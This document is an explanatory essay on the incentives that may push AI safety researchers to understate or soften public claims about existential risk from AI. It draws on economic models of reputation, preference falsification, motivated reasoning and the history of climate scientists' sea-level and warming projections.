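# Incentives that push AI safety researchers toward moderate claims about risk

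## What does it mean to moderate a claim about AI risk?

A moderated claim about AI risk is a public statement of risk that is lower, vaguer or narrower than what the speaker believes, or would believe without pressure to sound less worried. AI safety researchers sometimes face this pressure because they can lose a job, a collaboration or a hearing with officials by making an alarming statement. Some also fear that talk of human extinction will lead outsiders to dismiss the whole subject. People in the field disagree about how common moderated claims are, and about whether the rewards for sounding alarmed are just as strong.

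### The risk and the people who study it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A car theft harms one person, who can recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would harm a large part of humanity, but Bostrom did not count it as existential because humanity could recover. Extinction counts, and so does a future in which people survive but never regain the chance to shape their own affairs. Existential risk from AI is therefore the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future.

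Such an outcome could come about in two broad ways. One is misuse, in which people use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. The other is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. According to the report, experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe.

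Official documents often use the milder term "catastrophic risk." *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A company can therefore write a long and accurate assessment of catastrophic risk without addressing whether humanity survives.

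The same law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These are roughly the companies that people in the field call frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others that build the most capable models. Although they are called labs, they are businesses that sell products.

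A safety researcher works to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI. Many work inside frontier labs. Others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, or at METR and Apollo Research, which test the labs' models from outside. Some hold university posts, and some work for governments, at places such as the UK's AI Security Institute. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a drift away from universities, which cannot match the money and speed of the companies and the better-funded nonprofits. Researchers also move between these employers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Researchers with careers like his have had to keep the trust of several quite different audiences, and a remark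 that is harmless in one job may hurt them in the next.

Much of the public argument concerns p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field and a long-standing sceptic, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who has offered 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody giving such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

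The figures are also hard to compare because speakers mean different things by "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control for good, and that half of those cases end in extinction. One can honestly put the chance of doom at 20% and the other at 10%. The time span matters too. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over a decade and about 40% over fifty years, so a figure given without a time span is incomplete.

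### Five things a speaker can moderate

Lena, an invented researcher, thinks there is a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2050, and she would like governments to halt the largest training runs. She can soften each part of this view in a different way.

One way to moderate a claim is to state a lower probability. A journalist asks Lena for her p(doom) and she says "maybe five percent". She could give a low figure with less discomfort by answering a narrower question without saying so, such as the chance of literal extinction within ten years. The number would be a true answer to that question, but the journalist would misunderstand it.

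A speaker can moderate a claim by wording it vaguely. Lena tells a conference that "advanced AI raises serious governance challenges". She believes this, but nobody in the hall will guess that she puts the odds of disaster near one in three. Manner can also moderate a claim. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who sounds ashamed of the worry teaches the audience to find it shameful. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for some 25 years.

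Suppose a ministry invites Lena to explain the dangers of AI, and she talks about biased hiring software and AI-assisted bioterrorism. Both are real problems, but neither is the danger that worries her most. Some people recommend this as a tactic. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, lists topics that worried people have been told to raise instead, including job losses, bioterrorism and data centres' water use. It rejects the advice as dishonest and likely to backfire.

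A person can moderate the policy they ask for. Lena wants a halt but asks a legislator for mandatory safety testing. This may be the most common form of moderation in politics generally, where few people start by asking for everything they want.

Lena can moderate a claim by not making it. She might decline the interview, cut the paragraph on takeover from her paper, or never start the project that would have produced the paper. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff who expected the company's reviewers to block a publication would wonder why they should put time into the work.

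The five forms differ in how much evidence they leave. A stated probability is public, and anyone can compare it with what the same person said last year, but an abandoned project leaves no record. Studies of published estimates will therefore detect some moderation in stated probabilities but miss nearly all abandoned projects, so finding no moderation is weaker evidence of its absence than it looks.

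### Sincere belief, selective speech and misrepresentation

Suppose three experts each tell a parliamentary committee on biosecurity, "The AI danger this committee should act on first is biological weapons."

Suppose three experts testify to a committee about AI risk, and all three focus on biological weapons. The first believes they are the main danger and that loss of control is far-fetched. The second thinks loss of control is the greater threat, but she focuses on biological weapons because the committee has power over pathogens and not over AI training. If a member asks about loss of control, she will say what she thinks. The third also thinks loss of control is the greater threat, but he wants the committee to see him as a moderate. If asked about loss of control, he will dismiss it as science fiction.

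The first expert's belief is sincere, and there is nothing behind the statement for him to have moderated. A low estimate is no evidence of cowardice, and LeCun, for one, has never given much sign of holding a higher number in reserve. The second expert is speaking selectively. Her claim is honest, and it is also narrower than her belief; it counts as a moderated claim if pressure had a part in the choice, and as ordinary good sense if the committee's remit alone decided it. The third misrepresents his view. (Pressure can also work on the belief itself, so that a researcher comes to hold a lower estimate than the evidence alone would have given her. She is then sincere in the everyday sense, and her claim still falls under the second half of the definition. "Sincere" here means a belief that the speaker would hold without the pressure.)

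People who worry about AI disagree about when choosing which beliefs to state becomes misrepresentation. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who campaign for a halt to the race toward human-level AI, argued in a 2023 post that hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive. They mainly criticized colleagues who privately thought a saner world would stop the race but praised responsible scaling policies, under which a lab promises to match its safety measures to the growing power of its models. A commenter named Daniel answered that most people would call this misleading at worst, and that asking for a second-best policy is not dishonest. For example, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because $15 might pass.

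Daniel's example holds up on his own condition that the campaigner doesn't deceive people elsewhere about wanting $20. A campaigner who breaks that condition is doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* quotes him defining it as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private preference, which is what a person would express without social pressure. Lena can honestly ask for testing, but she falsifies her preference if she lets the legislator believe that testing is all she wants. Leahy and Alfour have a stronger case about this kind of conduct than about compromise itself.

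An outside observer can rarely tell which of the three experts is speaking. All three say the same sentence, and they differ only in what they privately believe and what they would have said under questioning. Expert estimates vary so widely that almost none looks suspicious on its face. If a weather forecaster understates the chance of rain, her record will show it, because rain will fall more often than she predicted. An existential catastrophe happens at most once, so nobody can score a p(doom) that way. A California law raises a similar difficulty. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a court enforcing it must work out what a company honestly believed.

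Accusations that researchers understate the risk are also hard to check. Someone who puts the danger at 50% may see any colleague who says 5% as a coward, even if that colleague is sincere. Leahy and Alfour report that many people in the field privately agree with them. They may be right, but they are campaigners, and readers cannot check the conversations they describe. Better evidence would compare one person's private and public statements, or what people say before and after they leave a job.

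### Where the pressure comes from

Four pressures could plausibly push a researcher like Lena to moderate. The most concrete is a lab's control over employment and access. A lab can dismiss staff, bind them by contract after they leave, and decide which outsiders get to examine its models. The lab employees who spoke publicly about extinction in September 2026 did so knowing this.

Academic standing is a second pressure. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the study of existential risk from AI as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young machine-learning researcher who needed a job or a good review from those academics had a reason to describe her work in other terms. Safety has since become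 popular with students, so this pressure may well have weakened.

Researchers who advise governments worry about credibility with officials. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, complains that most AI policy groups care too much about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. He blames their mistaken assumption that officials have heard the case and need careful persuading, when he believes most have never heard it.

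Finally, some researchers hold back because they worry that strong claims would hurt the cause. The 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 disagreed about whether this is wise. Four thought that some voices put people off with views that were too extreme or weird. Krueger, also among the 17, thought the field was too scared of phrases like "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention. The interviewer warned that the sample was not representative and included nobody from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised, so the count of four is weak evidence of how widespread the worry is.

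Researchers also moderate their claims because of a professional norm that is easy to mistake for one of these pressures. They learn to hedge by giving ranges, deferring to colleagues who disagree, and avoiding confident numbers where data are thin. Andrew Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, so experts rely on their best guesses. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 60% but says "10% to 50%" may be bowing to her employer or just following her training. The same norm also leads researchers to raise very low estimates, which the four pressures do not.

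Some incentives also push toward alarm. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies can profit from frightening talk. Tobacco firms answered bad news about their product by sowing doubt, while the AI industry, on his account, floods the public with possible future risks. US federal agencies have had limited interest in funding AI safety research, so most safety organisations rely on donors who give because they fear what advanced AI will do. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

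## How can an incentive change what an honest researcher says or believes?

A researcher who only wants to inform people can still end up understating a danger. Economists and psychologists have described several ways this can happen.

### Fear of looking biased

In *Political Correctness*, the economist Stephen Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor way to address racism. If she reports this, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist, and he will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad, even if she cares about her reputation only because she shares the policy maker's goals and wants him to listen to her next time.

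Advisers on AI can face the same problem. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new AI system is dangerous and thinks either answer is equally likely. He believes that 80% of the advisers he might hear from are unbiased and 20% are alarmists, who call every system high-risk. Unbiased advisers see evidence of high risk half the time and report what they see. Out of 100 advisers, 40 unbiased ones and all 20 alarmists will say "high risk", so hearing those words lowers the chance that his adviser is unbiased from 0.8 to 40/60, or about 0.67. Only unbiased advisers ever say "low risk", so after hearing that he is certain his adviser is unbiased.

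A warning lowers the minister's trust in an adviser even if it proves true. Suppose 80 of 100 advisers are unbiased, with evidence that is correct three times out of four, and the other 20 are alarmists who always warn. If the system turns out to be dangerous, 60 unbiased advisers and all 20 alarmists will have warned the minister, so his trust in someone who warned him falls from 0.8 to 0.75. If the system turns out to be harmless, his trust falls to 0.5. Morris proves more generally that whenever advice carries any information, the message that biased advisers favour lowers the speaker's reputation, whether or not it proves true. If the danger is human extinction, the minister could not learn the truth in time to revise his opinion of the adviser.

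This loss of trust matters because the minister will ask for advice again. If an adviser he trusts completely tells him that a second system is high-risk, he raises his estimate of the danger from 50% to 75%. If his trust has fallen to 0.67, he raises it only to 62.5%, so the first honest warning has halved the effect of the second. An unbiased adviser who expects the second system to matter more than the first therefore has a reason to say "low risk" about the first, against her own evidence, to preserve her credibility.

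Morris also proves that when advisers care enough about their reputations, the listener learns nothing from them. Unbiased advisers who see high risk start saying "low risk" to set themselves apart from alarmists, so the minister can't learn much from a reassurance, and he assumes that anyone who does warn him is an alarmist. Alarmists then have little to gain by warning him, so they start to sound moderate too. The minister can no longer tell the two groups apart and ignores everybody, which economists call a babbling equilibrium.

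The minister's suspicion also has benefits, because it gives alarmists a reason to report honestly now and then and helps him work out whom to trust later. Morris finds that the listener can end up better or worse off overall. Defenders of the pressure against alarmist talk in AI safety can use this part of the model, since a field that never penalised alarmists would soon have trouble getting officials to listen to anyone in it.

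Now suppose the minister also suspects that some advisers are company apologists, who call every system low-risk. He thinks 60% of advisers are unbiased, 20% are alarmists and 20% are apologists. Out of 100 advisers, 30 unbiased ones and 20 alarmists say "high risk", while 30 unbiased ones and 20 apologists say "low risk". His trust stays at 0.6 whichever message he hears, so an unbiased adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. Morris reaches the same result for two equal and opposite biases, but adds that if advisers could choose among more than two messages, they would cluster in the middle.

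The direction of the pressure depends on which bias the audience suspects more. If a minister suspects that 30% of advisers are alarmists and 10% are apologists, a warning lowers his trust in an adviser from 0.6 to 0.5, and a reassurance raises it to 0.75. If the two percentages are swapped, the warning raises his trust and the reassurance lowers it. A researcher can therefore gain trust by sounding calm to an official who has heard a lot about doomsayers, or by sounding worried to an activist who distrusts anyone with industry money. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) examines the opposite case, starting from the observation that professionals and experts often say plainly politically incorrect things in public.

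Morris notes that his result weakens if the adviser values honesty for its own sake, and can disappear if she can prove what evidence she saw. So the model applies best to a researcher's overall judgement of the danger, which nobody can check, and worst to a test result that another lab can reproduce.

### Fear of looking ill-informed

A forecaster who worries more about seeming bad at her job than about seeming biased may move her forecast toward what people already expect, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting*. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one forecaster's own research points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who take that forecast at face value can infer that her research pointed to 4%. But she thinks growth will probably be near 3%, which would make her research look a full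 point off. She would rather the clients thought her research had pointed to 3%, so she announces 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with that result would.

Clients may expect this and adjust for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the forecasts are then no longer too close to the common expectation on average, but they are less precise. In the simplest case, the forecaster reports only that growth will be "high" or "low", because her clients cannot trust finer detail that she would have a reason to distort. If the theory applies to AI, researchers would speak vaguely about the danger rather than quote a low number.

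Contests instead lead forecasters to exaggerate how their predictions differ from the common expectation. If a newspaper writes up only the most accurate forecaster of the year, a forecaster who correctly predicts an ordinary year shares the credit with many others, while one who correctly predicts an unusual year gets all of it. Forecasters who already know they are good and want others to notice also exaggerate, because skilled forecasters stray further from the common expectation.

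The evidence suggests that real forecasters exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen review studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts, which found that analysts strayed too far from the consensus and did not herd toward it. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but they also behaved in two ways that the standard theory had not predicted.

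Extinction forecasts don't fit this theory well, because nobody will ever score them against the outcome. But they can be judged against other people's forecasts instead. A young researcher who puts the danger at 60% in a department where the senior staff say 5% has a reason to report a lower number, because her colleagues will judge her estimate by comparing it with their own. A commentator competing for television invitations is closer to being in a contest, and has a reason to make his forecast more extreme. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't always make forecasters cautious.

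### Silence that breaks all at once

Sometimes a researcher keeps quiet because her colleagues would punish her for speaking. This is preference falsification, which Timur Kuran used in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. In his model, each person decides whether to side publicly with the government or the opposition by weighing the rewards, which grow with the size of the side she joins, against the discomfort of misrepresenting herself. She ignores her own effect on the outcome because it is negligible among millions of people. People who dislike the government therefore keep supporting it in public until enough others have changed sides.

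An invented example shows why it can be so hard to predict whether researchers will speak out. Ten researchers at a lab all privately want the company to slow down. The first will say so publicly once one colleague has, the second once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs ten. All ten stay silent until an eleventh colleague resigns and speaks out. The first researcher then joins, which makes two voices, so the second joins, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second researcher had needed three voices instead of two, only the first would have joined, even though a survey of private opinion would have found the same result in both cases.

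Kuran describes revolutions that well-placed people failed to foresee. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In Russia in 1917, two days before the monarchy fell, the Tsarina dismissed the general strike as "a hooligan movement". Historians have since found plenty of causes for both revolutions. Kuran thinks these causes are easy to find afterwards because a revolution brings hidden grievances into the open, which makes it look inevitable.

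The newsletter *AI #185* called lab employees' statements in September 2026 a "preference cascade". The term seems to fit, since Fortune (2026) reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, two current employees publicly confirmed parts of his warning.

Still, a burst of similar statements is weak evidence that people were hiding their views, because people also change their minds together when they all learn the same alarming thing in the same month. Some people also join a cascade without believing in it. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters moved to Khomeini's camp, which Kuran attributes to the growing rewards of being on the winning side. Similarly, when a field turns toward alarm, people who join late may be overstating their worry, including some who once understated it.

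### Waiting for someone else to look alarmed

The silent dissenters in Kuran's model know what they think, but people are often less sure and look to one another to judge how worried they should be. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room while smoke drifted in through a vent. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke.

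Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, built an argument about AI on this experiment in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm's main use was to let everyone know that everyone else knew it was acceptable to leave, so nobody had to feel foolish for getting up. He argued that nothing would ever do this for AGI, so a researcher who waited for social permission to worry aloud would never get it. The evidence would be like smoke under a door, "always going to be arguable", and people would still find it embarrassing to voice their worries on the eve of disaster.

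*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post about machine-learning (ML) researchers, restates the argument and offers some evidence for it. In a 2022 survey, 48% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The post's author found that hard to reconcile with how calmly the field talked in public, but changed the wording after a commenter pointed out that only 738 of about 4,271 researchers had responded, and that worried researchers were probably more willing to respond. The gap between the survey and the field's public tone may be real, but the researchers who sounded calm in public could easily be different people from those who gave worried answers.

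The researcher Katja Grace (2021) replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She looked at dangers that people had treated with great caution, such as the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA, and found no single moment at which worrying about them had become acceptable. Many people had already called AI a serious risk in public, and each of them made it a little easier for the next. On this view, researchers don't need a fire alarm to act on a risk that many of their colleagues already take seriously.

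Grace seems to have the stronger argument about "never", but the reluctance to go first can still be real and can delay a warning by years.

The post on mindset disagreements describes a habit that makes this reluctance feel respectable. Researchers like to make conservative predictions, and many take that to mean predictions in which nothing very strange happens. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the planning of a toll bridge to contrast two kinds of caution. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers will come as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. A researcher who lowers her estimate of catastrophe is being cautious in the accountant's sense. She can feel careful while doing it and may soon stop noticing that she lowered it.

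### How speech becomes belief

Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person's wishes affect how she looks for and weighs evidence. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can believe what they want only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. Such a case is easiest to build where the evidence is thin, as it is for AI catastrophe.

Lena, the invented researcher who privately puts the risk at 30%, could fool herself without cheating at any step. Suppose she runs a safety test that misses a real danger one time in five. If the result is reassuring, she accepts it. If it is alarming, she suspects a bug and runs the test again, up to three times in all. She will then miss a real danger 49% of the time instead of 20%. Checking a surprising result is good practice, and her only error is that she checks unwelcome results more often than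 welcome ones.

People may also come to believe what they say. In the best-known experiment on this, by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), Stanford students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks such as turning pegs. The experimenters then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Later, an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not lied, −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

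Festinger thought that $20 gave the students a good enough reason to lie, but $1 did not. In his view, the students paid $1 felt uncomfortable about saying something they didn't believe, a feeling he called cognitive dissonance, and they relieved it by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. If he was right, mild pressure changes beliefs more than strong pressure does. A researcher who softens a statement to keep her job knows why she did it, but one who softens it because a colleague mildly disapproved lacks a good enough reason and may end up believing the softer version.

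This prediction has not held up well. The experiment had only 20 students in each group. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. They used a later version of the method, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. According to dissonance theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more than people who feel they have no choice, but the researchers found no significant difference. People who wrote against their own opinion did move toward the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. So arguing for a view does seem to make people more favourable to it, but dissonance may not be the reason.

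In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found a similar effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where the organisers assign each team its side at random. Debaters became more confident in the side they had drawn, and their beliefs about the relevant facts shifted toward it too. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted both after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers.

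This is probably the closest evidence for what might happen to a safety researcher who explains her company's plans to journalists every week, but the two situations differ. Debaters argue an assigned side for an hour or so, while a career lasts for years, and nobody can randomly assign researchers to labs. People who think the danger is small may also be more willing to work at a lab, which would produce low estimates there without anyone changing her mind. A campaigner who writes about extinction every day may be persuading herself just as effectively that the danger is large.

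### Explanations that fit any estimate

With this many mechanisms to choose from, anyone can invent an incentive to explain almost any opinion about AI. A lab researcher who puts the risk at 5% can be accused of protecting the value of her shares, and one who says 50% can be accused of helping her employer make its products look powerful. A professor's low estimate can be put down to fear of ridicule, and a high one to wanting a grant. Each story sounds reasonable on its own, but together they could explain any estimate, so none of them is very informative. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without spoiling it. These stories are very easy to vary, and most would work just as well if the subject were nuclear war or climate change.

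They also don't settle whether moderate claims about risk are correct. A researcher who would lose money by sounding alarmed may still be right that the danger is small. Her incentive is a reason to trust her word less, but her arguments still need an answer.

A better explanation specifies the audience and the reward before anyone looks at the estimates, and it makes a prediction that could prove false. Under Morris's model, the same researcher should sound calmer to officials who suspect alarmism than to activists who suspect industry influence, even in the same month. The difference should be large for her overall judgement of the risk and small for test results that others can check. If she gives both audiences the same account, that is evidence against the explanation.

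Preference falsification should produce a gap between what people say privately and what they say under their own names. Anonymous surveys are one way to look for this gap, but anonymity may not change people's incentives. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis of an anonymous survey of economic forecasters, which concluded that they faced much the same incentives as forecasters who gave their names.

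Another test is to track researchers' public estimates of the risk after they leave a lab. If the job had changed only what a researcher said, her estimate should rise soon after she is free to speak, but if it had changed what she believed, the estimate might rise slowly or not at all. However, some people resign because they have become more worried, and their estimates would jump even if nobody had pressed them to keep quiet. Researchers who are laid off make a fairer comparison, because their opinion of the danger did not decide when they left.

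## Have scientists in other fields understated dangers for these reasons?

Climate scientists have published projections of warming since the 1970s, and many of them can now be compared with measurements. Critics have long accused these scientists of exaggerating the danger, while some of the scientists think their field has understated it.

### Hansen's complaint

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, testified in a lawsuit between carmakers and California's air regulator. He had said that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't think of one, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets when talking and emailing with experts. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) called this gap between private worry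 and public silence "scientific reticence".

James Hansen thought that money and standing were part of the reason scientists understated the danger of rising seas. In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. As Hansen remembered it, the scientists who called Mercer alarmist were seen as more authoritative, and cautious scientists did better at winning research money. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his own group and criticised the paper at a workshop.

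Hansen's most direct evidence comes from a conference in Massachusetts in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that strong greenhouse warming was under way. Participants told a reporter that most people there would say in a secret ballot that the warming had probably arrived. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This resembles what Kuran calls preference falsification. But nobody held the ballot, and Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that scientists were being reticent.

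Hansen's main example was a sea-level projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research for governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm this century. The range left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea, because the IPCC thought it understood the process too poorly to quantify it. The IPCC stated this omission, but many journalists still reported that the expected rise had shrunk. As an illustration, Hansen calculated that if the ice sheets added 1 cm between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubled every decade, the sea would rise about 5 m by the end of the century. He could not prove the doubling rate, but he was confident that it was a better guess than steady growth.

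### Erring on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues gathered earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with measurements. The clearest error was in sea level, where the IPCC's 2001 report had projected an average rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice had also shrunk much faster than the models had simulated. Temperature projections were more accurate, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had projected too much warming and too much sea-level rise. Overall, most of the errors were understatements. However, several teams were measuring the same sea, so the comparisons provide fewer independent tests than they seem to.

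Brysse and colleagues call the tendency to understate dangers "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and dispassion, and a frightening result provokes emotion, so they demand stronger evidence for it than for a dull one. This could bias a report that contains no false statement. In an invented example, ten equally good studies estimate sea-level rise, five at 30 cm and five at 90 cm, for an average of 60 cm. Reviewers ask for further confirmation of only the high estimates, and two of the five can be confirmed in time. The report omits the other three, and the average of the remaining seven is 47 cm.

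Fear of attack can also lead scientists to understate dangers. Between 2008 and 2011 Brysse and O'Reilly interviewed scientists who studied the ozone layer and the Antarctic ice. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that official assessments follow a "crying wolf principle". He suggested that scientists' best guesses were worse than the published ones for many of the IPCC's recent scenarios. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought that each report had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. He blamed this partly on the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

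The team nonetheless doubts that political attacks are the main cause. IPCC authors come from many countries, and most never faced the hostility that American climate scientists did. Geologists showed the same habit in a dispute that threatened no industry, when many resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. Anthony Hallam, a prominent opponent, found it "intuitively more satisfying" to look for familiar causes. If the team is right, researchers can understate a danger without being threatened.

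### Was it reticence or uncertainty?

Gavin Schmidt, who works at the same NASA institute as Hansen did, called this evidence "weak tea". In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Schmidt pointed to colleagues who had willingly made dramatic predictions, including the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice. He said he had criticised that prediction because it merely extended a curve, not because he disliked drama. He also complained that the theory is hard to refute, since nobody expects a reticent scientist to admit it, and that people can use it to dismiss any expert who rejects the catastrophe they favour.

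Stefan Rahmstorf, who led one of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues relied on, answered in the comments. He thought few scientists make dramatic predictions, because doing so brings ridicule, public attacks and a loss of credibility. He added that when many authors must agree on a text, they tend to settle on the least that all of them can accept.

Schmidt himself argues that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. That preference explains much of the 2007 sea-level projection, even if no one feared looking alarmist. The projection left out faster ice flow, so its range was too low if the ice did speed up. A forecaster who omits whatever she can't model will understate a danger if the missing parts mostly make it worse.

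The IPCC authors had considered other choices, though: presenting their range as a probable lower bound, or using rough estimates from simpler methods. Several of them told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true, but find it equally plausible that the authors were too cautious.

Temperature projections show little sign of bias in either direction. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from models published since 1970 with the warming that followed. Ten matched, four were too high and three were too low. Some of the misses came from wrong assumptions about future emissions, which depend on politics and economics. After adjusting for those, 14 of the 17 matched. Schmidt, a co-author, has a stake in the result, but the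 method is public and the temperature records come from five separate groups.

The evidence that scientists understated sea-level rise is more mixed than it looked in 2013. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), the IPCC's 1996 report projected a rise of almost 8 cm over thirty years, and the sea rose 9 cm. However, the report understated the ice sheets' share, the part that worried Hansen, by more than 2 cm. Its other components must have been too high, which kept the total close. In Hansen's own illustration, the ice sheets alone add 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, so it can soon be tested.

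Other researchers have moved closer to his position. An April 2026 paper warned that ice-sheet models still miss some processes, and that governments may need to plan for at least a metre of sea-level rise this century unless they cut emissions sharply, according to a summary by the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, a campaign group (*Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100*).

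### The models that ran too hot

Around 2020, several modelling groups produced results that were more alarming than the rest of the evidence. Their models had high climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), 18% of the new models put it above 5°C, while the IPCC judged 2.5°C to 4°C likely. Models with very high sensitivity reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age did poorly there too. The IPCC therefore gave them less weight, which lowered the projected warming in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with a plain average of the models.

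Both sides can cite this episode as evidence. The modelling groups published frightening numbers, which a strong version of the reticence theory would not predict. The official assessment then lowered those numbers, as Rahmstorf would expect of a consensus report, although there was evidence for lowering them.

That evidence now looks weaker. In *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 post on Skeptical Science, Zeke Hausfather found that the newest models on average simulated warming about a quarter faster than observed since 1970. But older models simulated warming too slowly to match the most recent years, and he thought it too early to say whether the faster-warming models were right.

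Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, found a flaw in the tests that had counted against the hot models. Natural swings in the climate had held temperatures down in recent decades, so models that were right about carbon dioxide could look too hot. The team also used satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy leaving. Both kinds of evidence pointed to more warming. The team's best estimate of short-term warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C (Aris 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more*).

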